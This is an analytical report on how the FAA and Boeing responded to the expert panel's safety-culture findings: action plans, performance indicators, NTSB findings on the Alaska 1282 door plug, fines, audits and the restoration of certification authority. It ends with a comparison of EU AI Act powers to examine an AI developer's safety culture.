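Critics of delegation argue that the conflict of interest is built into the system, and the House committee's Democratic staff reached the same conclusion in 2020. Elias reports that employee unions had warned by 2015 that the FAA lacked the resources to oversee more delegation. That year the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency had no comprehensive process for determining how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. ODA holders' employees were also doing much of the certification work at suppliers' factories with little or no FAA oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a more favourable account of the FAA's progress in March 2017, weeks after the agency approved the 737 MAX. It cited new training for the FAA's auditors, among other improvements.

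View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to give Boeing back its authority over airworthiness certificates in August 2023, while the panel was still working. The Inspector General found that the officials had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 relied on only three inspections.

Congress has given the FAA more influence over who does delegated work. Boeing still selects its unit members, but under the 2020 Act the FAA itself must approve them. The FAA must also assign safety advisers who talk regularly to unit members and monitor their work. These measures can keep out unsuitable people and give the rest someone outside Boeing to consult, but they do not affect pay, promotion or furlough ranking. Boeing could leave those decisions to the ODA's own managers. That would protect unit members from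 the managers of a delayed project, though the ODA's managers also work for Boeing.

The people who check Boeing's work are therefore unlikely to be fully independent while Boeing employs them. Moving them to the FAA would end Boeing's control over their careers, but Boeing would still have access to the agency's senior managers, who had already overruled the FAA's own engineers. Under either arrangement, a refusal to sign needs protection from managers who would rather settle the matter with Boeing.

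## What did the FAA and Boeing do about the recommendations?

Boeing had shown the expert panel a roadmap of improvements to the ODA and the SMS, but had not yet completed the changes (Finding 27). The panel recalled ICAO's concern about "natural drift", in which organisations slip away from their own procedures, and wanted people inside and outside Boeing to keep reviewing the work. In its final recommendations, it therefore asked Boeing to write an action plan within six months, with milestones for every recommendation, and share it with the FAA (Recommendation 51). It also asked the FAA to form a team from several disciplines to review what Boeing produced (Recommendation 52), and recommended that such a team meet the company regularly to check its progress (Recommendation 53).

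This partly filled a gap in the law, since Congress had not required Boeing to respond and the panel dissolved when it submitted its report. But Boeing would answer only to the FAA, and the panel did not ask either of them to publish the plan or the team's assessments.

### Ninety days instead of six months

Six months would have given Boeing until 26 August 2024, but FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker responded to the door plug accident by ordering the company to produce a comprehensive action plan within 90 days. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan*, Whitaker (2024) said he had required the plan to address both the panel's recommendations and the findings of the FAA's special audit.

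Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024, at a three-hour meeting in Washington. FAA staff had given detailed input throughout, with check-ins after 30 and 60 days, according to the FAA (2024). This probably improved the plan, but it also meant the agency was judging a document it had helped to shape. The FAA promised that a team of its experts would continually review whether the changes addressed the panel's recommendations, and that senior officials would meet Boeing every week and hold a broader review every month. This is close to what the panel wanted, although the FAA did not say whether the team included a safety culture specialist.

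The public got an 11-page summary (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders could not tell from it whether Boeing had set a milestone for each recommendation.

After the accident, the FAA ordered Boeing to address the panel's advice, which Section 103 had not required Boeing to do. The accident also shifted attention towards the factory. Whitaker told the subcommittee that Boeing had committed to better training, stronger oversight of suppliers, more quality checks during production, simpler procedures with more input from the people who use them, modern technology for managing tools and parts, and encouraging employees to speak up without fear of reprisal. Nineteen of the panel's 53 recommendations concern unit members, pilots or human factors, but neither Whitaker's list nor the one the FAA issued in May mentions these subjects.

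### Six measures of production

Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* (2026), a progress page that the company updated in July 2026, groups the plan into four areas: training the workforce, simplifying plans and processes, eliminating defects, and improving the safety and quality culture. Boeing also chose six key performance indicators:

- the share of employees it considers proficient in core skills;
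- hours of rework caused by faulty parts from suppliers and from Boeing's own fabrication plants;
- shortages of parts from those sources per day;
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly;
- "travelers", the jobs that are still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory;
- quality faults per aircraft that get as far as the final checks before delivery.

If a bracket arrives late and the aircraft moves down the line without it, someone has to install it later, perhaps after reopening panels that other mechanics have closed. Each of these out-of-order jobs, called travelers, is another opportunity for a mistake, so a fall in their number is a good sign. Each indicator also has a limit that triggers corrective action through the SMS. If the limit were 10 travelers per aircraft and the average rose to 15, Boeing would have to act before a defect reached an airline.

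This answers one of the panel's criticisms fairly well, because the panel had told Boeing to connect its performance measures to the SMS. Measuring proficiency is also better than counting who has finished a course. But all six indicators concern production, and a bad safety culture could make some of them look better. For example, hours of rework can fall because mechanics make fewer mistakes or because they hide them. To tell which, the FAA would need to know whether people on the production line still report their errors.

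Boeing has described these indicators publicly without giving their values. The aviation analyst Scott Hamilton wrote that Boeing had to meet all six before the FAA would let production return to its earlier rates, and that the company had released little data to support its claims of progress. The FAA can see more than the public, and Whitaker said its inspectors monitored the indicators and would independently assess any early signs of risk.

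### What Boeing offered for particular recommendations

Boeing says it has developed detailed plans and deliverables for each of the panel's recommendations and continues to share its actions with the FAA. Its progress page lists actions without the panel's recommendation numbers, but it is often clear which recommendation an action addresses.

| The panel recommended | Boeing's account in July 2026 | Information still missing |
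|---|---|---|
| Better anonymity in Speak Up, and feedback to people who report (9–11) | Stronger confidentiality, and updates on the status and outcome of each report | Whether employees trust it more, and how long they wait |
| Recording concerns that employees raise informally with managers (12) | A simpler tool for entering a possible product hazard and assessing its risk | Whether managers must enter what employees tell them |
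| Expanding the SMS Champions Program to all sites (21) | An "enhanced" programme | How many sites and work areas have champions |
| A larger supply of unit members (36) | More capacity, and a better pipeline to replace people who retire | How many joined and left, and how experienced they are |
| Completing the ODA reorganisation (38) | Completed, with dozens of new senior managers | Who now decides unit members' pay and furlough ranking |
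| Evaluating whether the reorganisation works (39) | Survey results that show less interference | The percentages |
| Faster development of human factors as a discipline (49) | A new chief engineer for human factors | How much authority the post carries in a dispute |

The reorganisation and the human factors post are the most solid entries, since an inspector could confirm each of them. The survey of unit members could be just as valuable. The panel had complained that Boeing offered no figures on whether its protections for these members worked, and the company now says a growing percentage of them report that they can do their delegated work without interference. But that description would fit a rise from 60% to 65% as well as one from 90% to 95%, and the two would imply very different levels of pressure on Boeing's engineers.

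Boeing also reports that it has given safety and quality training to more than 160,000 employees, but the panel had criticised the company for measuring its training by the number of people who completed it. Boeing's *CASO Report 2025* (2025), the annual report of its chief aerospace safety officer, describes how the company extended the SMS beyond engineering into production, product support and the supply chain.

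Boeing's list includes no action on several of the panel's harder recommendations: more independent investigations of employees' reports, external assessments of safety culture, a procedure for deciding which business decisions need a safety review, and more authority for the top pilot. Boeing may well be working on all of these, since it says it has a plan for every recommendation. It would be useful to know how far Boeing has got with them, because these proposals would most limit what its managers can decide by themselves.

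### The FAA accepts everything

The FAA responded to the 50-page report on 5 September 2024 with a four-sentence statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which the panel had addressed 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. It therefore also accepted the panel's advice on the FAA's own safety culture, staffing and dealings with unit members.

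Section 103 required the FAA to explain itself publicly only for recommendations it rejected, and the FAA accepted them all. It therefore did not have to say which it considered urgent, when it expected results, or what would count as completing a recommendation as vague as "Mature all pillars of SMS". Its statement gives no such dates or tests, only an assurance that the agency is "tracking the completion of each one".

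Whitaker also told Congress that month that the FAA was revising its approach to safety management, and that he and his deputy would both sit on the executive committee that oversees it. He didn't say what the FAA had done to stop its managers from overruling unit members and the agency's engineers without consulting them.

### A compulsory safety management system

Boeing's SMS was still voluntary when the panel examined it. At the Senate hearing on the report in April 2024, Cantwell called for "a real SMS with teeth", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Later that month, the FAA issued a rule that requires Boeing to have an SMS. Section 102 of the 2020 Act had ordered the rule, which covers companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate. A manufacturer that neglects a compulsory SMS breaks the law, rather than just risking the loss of the FAA's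 recognition as it would with a voluntary one.

Boeing's move from the voluntary system to the compulsory one has been slow. In an interview with FlightGlobal the year after the accident, Boeing's safety chief still spoke of being "well on our journey" with the voluntary system. Boeing has since submitted an implementation plan for its airliner business to the FAA, but in July 2026 it still described the move as work to come.

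A legal duty to have an SMS also achieves little unless someone checks that the system works. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), published six months after the rule, found that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's SMS was effective.

The Act requires manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics that makes safety the "highest priority," and the FAA cannot drop those words. Boeing can still call safety "our foundation" in its SMS policy, but its code must rank safety first. An inspector can easily confirm that the code contains the phrase, but it is much harder to show that a manager violated the code by keeping to a delivery date.

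### Ethics training for unit members

Congress changed the law on ODAs again in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which became law on 16 May, less than three months after the panel reported. The contents list in *Section 408 of PL 118-63* includes sections on sharing best practice about ODAs, training unit members, and disclosing information from safety management systems.

The training section requires ethics training for unit members. Members already doing delegated work must complete it within 60 days of the FAA approving the training programme, according to the notes in *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*. The training may help a newcomer recognise improper pressure and feel entitled to resist it. However, the panel had not recommended ethics training, and it was mainly concerned about the people who manage unit members.

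### How many recommendations are complete?

Neither the FAA nor Boeing appears to have published a count of completed recommendations. None turned up in web and news searches, in the FAA's statements about the panel's report, or on Boeing's progress page. The FAA's database of committee documents lists the report's status as "Open", but that label covers the whole report and doesn't show how many recommendations are unfinished.

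Searches also did not find the report that the FAA owed Congress by 26 February 2025, or any public statement of whether the agency considers Boeing able to perform all its delegated functions safely. The FAA lists reports required by law on its *Reports to Congress* web page, but Section 103 did not require it to publish this one, so the agency may have sent it privately to the committees.

A letter from Cantwell to the FAA's acting Administrator, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), hints that the FAA's conclusion about Boeing's delegated work had not arrived on time. On 1 April 2025, five weeks after the deadline, she asked for an analysis of whether Boeing had met the FAA's conditions for keeping its ODA. She cited the expert panel's report but no FAA conclusion. She would probably have mentioned one if she had received it, though the omission is not proof.

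### How Boeing regained its powers

The FAA's decisions about Boeing's powers are therefore the best public evidence of what it thinks of the company. When the panel reported, the FAA was issuing the airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX and 787. It had taken over that task for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems.

In January 2024 the FAA also capped production of the MAX. Whitaker said that inspections after the door plug accident had revealed unacceptable problems in Boeing's quality system, and that the cap would remain a way to achieve "system stability" and compliance with quality procedures. In late September 2025 the limit was still 38 aircraft a month, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). The cap cost Boeing sales without requiring the FAA to take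 over any of Boeing's work. But if Hamilton is right that higher output depended on the six indicators, Boeing had a much stronger financial reason to reduce rework than to make employees trust Speak Up.

#### The renewal of May 2025

The FAA had come closest to setting conditions about culture in May 2022, when it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. In the renewal letter, which Cantwell quoted, FAA manager Ian Won wrote that the agency would review Boeing's progress on interference, the independence of unit members, corrective actions, the procedures manual, self-audits and the SMS. He expected "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal. The panel later found weaknesses in most of these areas.

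In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorization for another three years from 1 June. It said it had "closely monitored specific criteria and observed improvements in most areas", as quoted in Aviación al Día's *FAA Extends Program Allowing Boeing to Perform Certain Tasks* (2025). In that sentence the FAA did not say whether the criteria were Won's or which areas had not improved. Its choice of another three-year term suggests that it still had doubts.

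#### Alternate weeks, then full authority

After the Inspector General criticised the lack of criteria for returning authority to Boeing, the FAA agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. On 26 September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 29 September, alternating weeks with the FAA. The announcement mentions a "thorough review of Boeing's ongoing production quality" but gives no criteria, so the public cannot tell whether Boeing met a standard the FAA had set beforehand.

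The FAA also argued that returning the authority to Boeing would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. While doing so, they would observe Boeing's safety culture and check that employees could report problems without fear of retribution. The FAA did not say that Boeing had already passed such a check.

The FAA gave the same kind of reason on 17 July 2026, when it restored full authority over these certificates for both aircraft from 20 July. It based the decision on the production findings from the alternate weeks and mentioned safety culture only once, among the things it would continue to observe.

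Relying on production data is reasonable for this task, because inspection results are direct evidence of whether a finished aircraft matches its design. They also indirectly test the unit's independence, because members under pressure to approve aircraft would presumably have reported fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors did. But the comparison does not show whether a mechanic earlier on the line would report a mistake.

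The FAA has been more cautious about design. On 3 August 2026 it certified the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and pilot alerts. Ten years earlier it had delegated to Boeing the certification of MCAS, which involved all of these subjects.

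## What does later evidence say about the findings and about change at Boeing?

The panel may have described the Boeing of 2023 accurately even if the company has improved since. The panel's accuracy is easier to check than Boeing's improvement, because an accident investigation, an audit and a fine have produced evidence that the panel did not gather. There is less evidence about whether Boeing has changed, and much of it comes from the company or its long-standing critics.

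### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a door plug came out of the left side of the fuselage at 14,830 feet, leaving a hole about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, but the rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy in the row in front. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

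*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton. On 18 September 2023, workers there removed four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upward and opened it so that others could repair rivets on the frame beside it. The next day somebody closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for certain technicians, but none of them was at work at the time, according to the NTSB's press release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

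Boeing delivered the aircraft the following month. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (2025) reported that the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over 154 flights until it slipped past the fittings that held it in. Investigators said even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Boeing's rules require workers to create a removal record whenever they disturb a part that has already passed inspection. The record lists the work needed to restore the part and the inspections that must follow. Nobody created one for this plug, so no inspector checked it after the repair. The investigators never learned who had opened or closed it.

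The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It also blamed the FAA for surveillance and audit planning that failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with that process.

Airlines then inspected almost all of the 171 aircraft covered by the FAA's emergency order and found the four bolts in place on every plug they checked. The fault was therefore rare, but Boeing's workers seldom had to open a plug during production, so we can learn little from these inspections about how well workers followed the rules when they opened one.

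### A procedure that kept growing

The instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and listed more exceptions than cases in which a worker needed a removal record. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the investigators that when employees failed to follow the instruction, the company tried to clarify it or add information, and it became more complex over time.

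Boeing also sent out alerts. One on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before the workers in Renton opened the plug, reminded all employees of the rules for documenting removals.

The panel had criticised Boeing's safety management documents for their volume, complexity and constant revision. The NTSB found similar faults in an ordinary factory procedure while investigating an accident. This finding is good independent support for the panel because it did not come from reading the same documents, and it extends the criticism to instructions that mechanics use every day.

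The investigation also complicates the panel's account of reporting, because it found that employees had reported a real weakness and Boeing was slow to act. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees submitted 35 reports about the removal procedure through the Speak Up portal. The count covers all of Boeing's airliner factories, and some of the reports may have followed the accident. Boeing had started a formal risk assessment of the procedure but had not finished it when it built the accident aircraft.

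The FAA did no better. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but did not specifically cite the removal procedure in any of them. Yet inspectors told the NTSB they knew of the procedure's history, and it had featured in 16 compliance cases since 2018. The agency normally destroyed such records five years after closing a case, which made older patterns harder to see.

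### What production workers knew and feared

After the accident, the investigators interviewed 15 people connected with 737 production, including quality staff, front-line managers and some contractors from Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. None of them could say what an SMS was or what Boeing's safety policy required. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work.

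The investigators chose these 15 workers for their connection with the accident, so the result is only a rough guide to how many such workers could describe an SMS. If they had been picked at random, it would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 18% could. The result still agrees with the panel's finding that many employees did not know the SMS or its purpose.

The FAA employee who advised Boeing on its SMS nevertheless told the investigators that the company had done well in developing it. The FAA had accepted the system because Boeing had established the necessary processes and procedures. Most of the FAA inspectors interviewed had not yet attended SMS training, which supports the panel's doubts about whether the agency could oversee such a system.

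The evidence on fear is more mixed. Most of the production workers felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most of them did not consider it undue, and none had felt pressed to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals. The leader of the door team did not trust the reporting systems to be anonymous, and felt that he suffered reprisals while Boeing searched for the people who had opened the plug.

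Javier de Luis, the panel member from MIT, gave the Senate Commerce Committee a more negative account in April 2024. He described "a very real fear of retribution and payback if you held your ground", according to the transcript that Cantwell (2024) published as *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*. The two accounts are compatible. Mentioning a problem to a manager who agrees is easy, but de Luis was talking about people who keep raising a problem when the company wants them to stop. Most mechanics may rarely be in that position.

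De Luis also explained why the panel wanted Aviation Safety Action Programs at every Boeing site. Under these programs, a mechanic who isn't sure whether he put the locking pins in a panel can report his doubt without losing his job. The company first makes sure the aircraft is safe, then asks whether its training or procedures caused the mistake. A report like that at Renton could have prevented the loss of the door plug.

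#### A survey that never took place

The NTSB wanted better evidence than 15 interviews, so it developed a safety culture survey for Boeing's employees and planned to launch it on 1 October 2024. About two weeks before that date, the machinists' union began a seven-week strike that effectively halted production. In December the agency abandoned the survey because the answers would no longer have described the culture of September 2023.

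It therefore concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or determine whether there had been harmful pressure on the production line. The accident is good evidence of poor training, a bad procedure and corrective actions that did not work. It does not prove that managers' attitudes caused the bolts to go missing, or directly confirm everything the panel said about culture.

### The special audit

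The FAA responded to the accident with a six-week special audit of 737 MAX production at Boeing and Spirit. A New York Times article in the Oman Observer reported that the agency found "multiple instances" in which the companies failed to comply with quality requirements. At Boeing, the problems were in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control.

The auditors carried out 89 product audits at Boeing, which checked whether particular parts of its production met the requirements. Boeing passed 56 and failed 33 (37%), according to Newsweek (2024).

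That is an alarming share for a factory that had been under scrutiny for five years, but it isn't an estimate of how many aircraft had defects. A mechanic could cause a failed audit by using an unapproved tool or by installing a faulty part, and the FAA did not publish the details needed to distinguish such cases. It also did not publish results from an earlier audit designed the same way. The result supports the panel's concern that Boeing's factory practices fell short of its written procedures, but a compliance audit cannot show why.

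The Herald's *Boeing quality proving difficult to recapture* (2024) recounted one Boeing quality inspector's allegations that the Renton factory had lost track of some 400 faulty parts and that the company had hidden some parts from the FAA before an inspection. A memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) provides firmer evidence of a different problem. Boeing allowed employees doing some fabrication and sub-assembly work around Seattle and in Salt Lake City to inspect the quality of their own work, and the FAA acknowledged that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

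### A unit member under pressure

The most direct support for the panel's findings on delegated certification is a $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September 2026, when the FAA and Boeing confirmed it to Reuters, according to Infobae (2026).

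The FAA found hundreds of quality system violations at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Wichita. It also found that Boeing had presented two aircraft for airworthiness certificates although neither qualified. In another case, a member of the ODA unit had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with FAA standards. A Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to approve it anyway so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule.

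This happened at least two years after Boeing reorganised its ODA to prevent such pressure. The panel had warned that the new structure still allowed interference, and this was an example involving a specific aircraft and a delivery date.

The case doesn't show how common such pressure was. It may have been one incident among thousands of approvals, and it is mildly encouraging that the FAA learned about it.

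According to the FAA, $3.1 million was the most the law allowed. That is less than twice the annual bonus that the head of Boeing's airliner business received for 2022. Senator Richard Blumenthal said Boeing could easily absorb fines like this as a cost of doing business. He is probably right about the money, but the production cap, which lasted until October 2025, must have cost the company far more.

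### The request for another panel

In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to comprehensively review the safety culture of Boeing's airliner business (recommendation A-25-22, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*). The NTSB also said that the panel's findings should inform Boeing's safety management system as the company develops it and integrates it into its quality system.

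Searches found no formal reply from the FAA to the request. On the day the board announced its conclusions, the agency said in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "has fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing" and would continue its aggressive oversight, but this doesn't answer the request. FAA inspectors do observe Boeing's safety culture, but they are not an independent panel.

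The NTSB suggested that the FAA could apply the first panel's methods to Boeing's production lines, so it evidently thought them worth using again. It described the panel as having focused on the ODA unit, which understates the panel's scope, because the panel had also interviewed production workers and examined the SMS of the whole airliner business. But the panel had published no figures for Renton or any other factory, and 16 months after its report the investigators had no usable data on safety culture.

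They also wanted data that were "accurate and ongoing". A second panel that reports once and dissolves would not provide ongoing data unless Boeing or the FAA kept repeating its measurements. If the FAA convened the panel on its own initiative, the panel might also lack the right Congress gave the first one to read Boeing's unredacted records.

### Did Boeing ignore the recommendations?

The panel members' testimony in April 2024 can't establish whether Boeing has changed, because they had finished their interviews before the accident and were describing what they had already found. Three months later, some of them were openly dissatisfied.

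De Luis told Newsweek that Boeing had "basically parroted back our own words" in the public summary of its action plan, without explaining how it would make the changes. He said he had not seen a more detailed plan. Rich Plunkett, a panel member from the engineers' union SPEEA, had obtained the detailed plan but could not share it. He said it showed the same lack of introspection and did not address the root causes of Boeing's safety problems. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, said that Boeing had followed none of the recommendations. Boeing replied that the panel's report was a key source for its plan, and claimed in the summary that it had already adopted some of the recommendations.

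These complaints came in July 2024, before the end of the six months the panel had allowed for an action plan. They fairly criticised the plan's secrecy, but it was too early to conclude that Boeing had ignored the advice. Boeing has since reported acting on several recommendations, including the one to complete the ODA reorganisation. Plunkett's objection is harder to dismiss, because a company can carry out every recommendation without asking why its employees distrust it.

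Two former Boeing managers were still unconvinced two years later, when Zonebourse, a French financial news site, interviewed them in August 2026. Merle Meyers, who left in 2023, said people were still telling him about increased pressure on production, quality and engineering teams, and he was very worried about how Boeing tracks rejected parts. Ed Pierson, who now runs the Foundation for Aviation Safety, considered Boeing's measures insufficient. Both men know the factories well, but their information about recent conditions is second-hand, and people with complaints are more likely to contact them than people without.

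Boeing told the same site that its customers, industry experts, politicians and employees could see improvements in how it worked. SPEEA, whose members are among those best placed to confirm or deny this, declined to comment on the documentary that prompted the article. Neither SPEEA nor the machinists' union appears to have published a new survey comparable to the ones they gave the panel.

### Good news or bad news in the number of reports

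Boeing's own figures are hard to interpret. The doubling of Speak Up reports in 2023 is ambiguous because the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = problems that employees could report × share that they do report

A hypothetical factory receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next. The table gives three explanations that fit those figures equally well.

| | Problems | Share reported | Reports |
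|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if employees speak up more | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if quality gets worse | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if quality and reporting both improve | 500 | 40% | 200 |

A fall in reports could also mean two things: there are fewer defects, or workers are reporting a smaller share of the ones they see. Telling these apart requires a separate count of defects. Inspectors could examine a random sample of aircraft at one stage of assembly, note every defect that the workers there could have seen, and check how many the workers had already reported. If the workers had reported 30 of 50 such defects, the share would be 60%. Repeating the check every year would show whether that share had risen, even if the total number of reports fell.

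Boeing could do something like this by comparing the number of reports with the hours of rework and unfinished jobs it already tracks. But it hasn't published those figures or the percentages from its survey of unit members.

The best outside evidence of better production is the FAA's comparison of its own findings with Boeing's during the alternate weeks. The cracks that led the FAA to order inspections of about 471 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in August 2026 don't contradict it, because the comparison concerned new aircraft, and a crack that develops in service can have causes unrelated to how factory workers behave. But the factory improvements were still incomplete in June 2025, a year and a half after the accident, when the NTSB was asking Boeing for a clear version of the removal procedure and regular training on it.

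### The inspector general's audits

The FAA's assurances are an important part of the case that Boeing has improved, but their value depends on how well the agency oversees the company. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the October audit that found the FAA had never assessed the effectiveness of Boeing's SMS, also examined how the agency resolved production problems and handled allegations of undue pressure in the factories. It was critical of much of the agency's oversight, and concluded that the processes for identifying and resolving production problems were not effective.

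The FAA neither used data to decide what to audit nor structured its audits to assess Boeing comprehensively, AIN (2024) reported. It also did not require its inspectors to review "first article inspections", the checks on whether a supplier can make a part that matches the approved design. The office made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The FAA set target dates from September 2025 to March 2028 for its responses, so it was planning to return powers to Boeing while parts of its own oversight still needed fixing.

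A narrower audit from April 2026 bears on the panel's concern about how the FAA treats its own specialists. In two incidents in 2023, a device meant to protect the 737 MAX's engines let smoke into the aircraft. The FAA's accident investigators wanted to change takeoff procedures until Boeing and the engine maker had a permanent solution. Another FAA group, which had the final say, decided against it. The inspector general found that the agency had followed its policy but this group had not addressed all the investigators' safety concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. The panel had described agreements between Boeing and senior FAA managers rather than a dispute between FAA groups, but in both situations specialists' objections could go unanswered.

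The inspector general opened another audit in November 2026. It covers the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and of their suppliers in the United States and abroad, which the office last examined in 2008. It will also assess the agency's recently revised method for rating risk, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). The office cited the door plug accident and several critical reports as reasons for the audit. There are no findings yet, and because the audit examines the FAA, it may reveal little directly about Boeing's culture.

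The inspector general's audit begins as Boeing seeks to raise 737 MAX production from 42 aircraft a month to 47. Delays in the Renton wing shop have held the increase back, and Boeing says it won't rush. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that the company is also preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its airliner workforce. Refusing to rush would be a good sign if it is a choice and not just a result of the delays. The job cuts are more worrying, because the NTSB listed the loss of experienced workers among the failures that allowed the door plug to leave Renton without bolts. The panel had told Boeing to write a procedure for deciding which business decisions need a safety review. To check whether Boeing has done so, a reviewer could start by asking for the safety review of these cuts.

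### Why any improvement is hard to credit to the panel

Even if Boeing's factories are safer than in 2023, the panel may not be the reason. Its report came out seven weeks after the accident, during the FAA's special audit. Within months the FAA had capped production and put more inspectors in the factories, and a new rule had made a safety management system compulsory. Boeing later changed its chief executive and bought back the fuselage business from Spirit. Any of these could have reduced defects.

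Boeing's action plan had to address the findings of both the special audit and the panel, so if Boeing now trains its mechanics better, it may be responding to the panel, the auditors or both.

The panel's influence is more plausible in areas that the accident did not bring to the FAA's attention, such as the new human factors post. But Boeing's leaders had told the panel before it reported that they intended to strengthen human factors, so the panel may have sped up a change that was already coming.

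Without baseline figures from the panel, a later survey cannot measure how much has changed since 2023. Even with them, it could not separate the panel's effect from the accident's, because both happened at almost the same time. To separate the two effects, Boeing would have had to introduce some recommendations at different sites on different dates. For example, it could have expanded the SMS Champions Program at Everett six months before doing so at Charleston, and checked whether trust rose first at Everett.

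## Can any current law order a review of an AI developer's safety culture?

None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States lets a government order an outside panel to examine a developer's safety culture, as Congress did with Boeing. The European Union comes closest. Its officials can demand information about how a developer manages risk, appoint outside experts to test the developer's models, and sometimes question its staff. But these powers come from different parts of the law and don't all apply to the same things. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, though the auditors will measure each developer against its own safety plan.

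### Europe's powers over models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and stricter rules for the most capable ones, which it treats as a possible "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its powers to enforce them against developers began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

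The mildest of these powers is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer must hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess whether it complies. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

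The European Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It settled the rules for their work in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The experts can get access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the experts do, whereas Boeing knew of every request the panel made.

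The independence rules are also stricter than those for most of the Boeing panel, which included Boeing suppliers. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer or any of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

But all this access is to the model, and an expert could study every weight without learning whether an engineer had been afraid to delay a test. The regulation doesn't give the experts power to interview employees or require the Commission to publish what they find. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Officials could use it to ask about culture, but the developer would presumably choose who speaks for it.

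### A culture standard in a voluntary code

The Act doesn't use the term safety culture for these developers, but the code of practice that accompanies it has a close equivalent. The code's chairs describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. In Measure 8.3, developers who sign it commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the final text, includes the indicators that the drafters gave as examples:

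- leaders clearly communicate the company's safety framework to staff;
- people can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework;
- employees actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports;
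- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Most of the expert panel's findings about reporting at Boeing would fit under one of these headings. A survey would produce the kind of figures that the panel's report lacked, but the drafters offered surveys only as an example of an indicator, so a developer could promote its risk culture in other ways and never run one.

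Suppose a developer that signed the code surveys its staff, and 45% of its safety researchers say they would hesitate to object to a release date. The AI Office could probably demand the results under Article 91, since they bear on whether the developer is doing what it promised. If the developer has no survey, the AI Office can ask why, but it has no clear power under the rules on models to survey the staff itself. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to publish survey results.

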